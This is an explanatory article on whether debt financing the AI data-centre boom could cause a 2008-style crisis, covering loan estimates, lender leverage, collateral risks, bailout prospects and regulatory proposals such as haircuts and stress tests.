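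AI debt is too small to cause losses on the scale of 2008. The IMF estimated in April 2009 that losses on American loans and securities would reach $2.7 trillion, about 19% of American GDP. The same share of today's economy would be about $6 trillion. Private loans are hard to count, but S&P put the whole private credit industry at $1.6 trillion in February, according to BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* (2026). If 15% of that went to AI and information technology, private funds had lent those sectors about $240 billion. The Swiss bank UBS gave a higher estimate of $450 billion in private debt to technology companies by August 2025 (PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tap Private Credit to Fuel AI Growth*). Even with the higher figure, AI debt totals only about $1.5 trillion.

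Most of that $1.5 trillion is also owed by companies that can pay. If weak borrowers owed a third of it, half of that debt went into default, and lenders recovered half of the defaulted amount, lenders would lose about $125 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. American banks have about $2.5 trillion of capital, so they could survive even if they bore the whole loss.

The difference in how lenders borrow matters just as much. An investment bank with $30 of assets for each dollar of capital became insolvent after losing little more than 3% of its assets. A fund that has borrowed $1 for each $1 from investors can lose half its assets before its bank loses anything. Investment banks also borrowed much of their money overnight, so their lenders could pull out within days. Investors in most private funds have to wait months or years to get their money back.

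The comparison is less reassuring on collateral and opacity. Another family can live in a repossessed house, but few companies need a campus as large as Hyperion or Jupiter, and used chips would flood the market in a bust. The BIS warns that companies may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. If two lenders each lend $80 million against the same $100 million batch of chips, the chips can cover at most $100 million of the $160 million owed. Lenders who suspect this but can't check may stop lending to sound companies too.

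### Can the strongest companies absorb the losses?

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to financial stability "moderate" in *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin published in January 2026. The strongest argument for that view is how much cash the biggest borrowers generate. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together took in $117.5 billion from operations in the third quarter, almost as much as the $125 billion loss in the example.

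They could also use unwanted data centres. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have their own work to run on spare machines, while Oracle relies more on outside customers. If OpenAI left an Oracle site, Microsoft might rent it cheaply, and the site's lenders would recover more of their money than if it stood empty.

But rich companies have no duty to repay other companies' debts. In a bust, they would probably save cash by ordering less, which would hurt the weaker suppliers and developers that depend on them. The rich companies' financial strength makes a collapse of the whole financial system unlikely, but it doesn't protect a private fund that has lent to a neocloud.

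### Would the government step in?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the American government might guarantee borrowing for AI chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other American labs would replace one that failed.

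Sacks's argument works for customers, who could switch from ChatGPT to Claude within a day. It works less well for creditors, because a rival that took over OpenAI's customers wouldn't take over its $730 billion of computing contracts. Pressure for a rescue would therefore come mainly from suppliers and lenders. A rescue would encourage them to take bigger risks next time, and even the hope of one makes it easier for weak companies to borrow today.

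The Federal Reserve could support the bond market without rescuing any particular company. In 2020 it offered to buy up to $750 billion of corporate debt, including bonds of some companies that had just been downgraded to junk. It bought only about $14 billion, because the offer persuaded other investors to return. A similar offer might stop a panic, but it couldn't make data centres profitable if they lacked customers.

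Preventing a crisis would probably cost less. The BIS wants regulators to collect detailed figures on private loans and on banks' links to the funds that make them. It also recommends minimum "haircuts", which limit how much a lender can advance against a security. With a 20% haircut, a fund can borrow at most $80 against a $100 bond, so the lender can recover the loan by selling the bond unless its value has fallen by more than a fifth.

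Some creditors aren't waiting for national rules. Wisconsin's utility regulator set new credit requirements for data centre operators in one utility's area, and Oracle sued the regulator over them, Milwaukee NNS reports. If a utility builds power lines for a customer that later leaves, requirements like these can protect the utility and the households that would otherwise pay for the lines.

Stress tests, in which regulators work out what banks would lose in an imagined crisis, have begun to cover private lenders. In 2025 the Federal Reserve tested large American banks against heavy losses at non-bank lenders and found that the banks could cope. That December the Bank of England started an exercise to see how banks and private funds would react to each other in a severe downturn. A useful test for AI debt would assume that OpenAI stops paying, Oracle's credit rating falls to junk and chip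 prices halve in the same year, and would require each bank to add up its loans across the whole financing chain.
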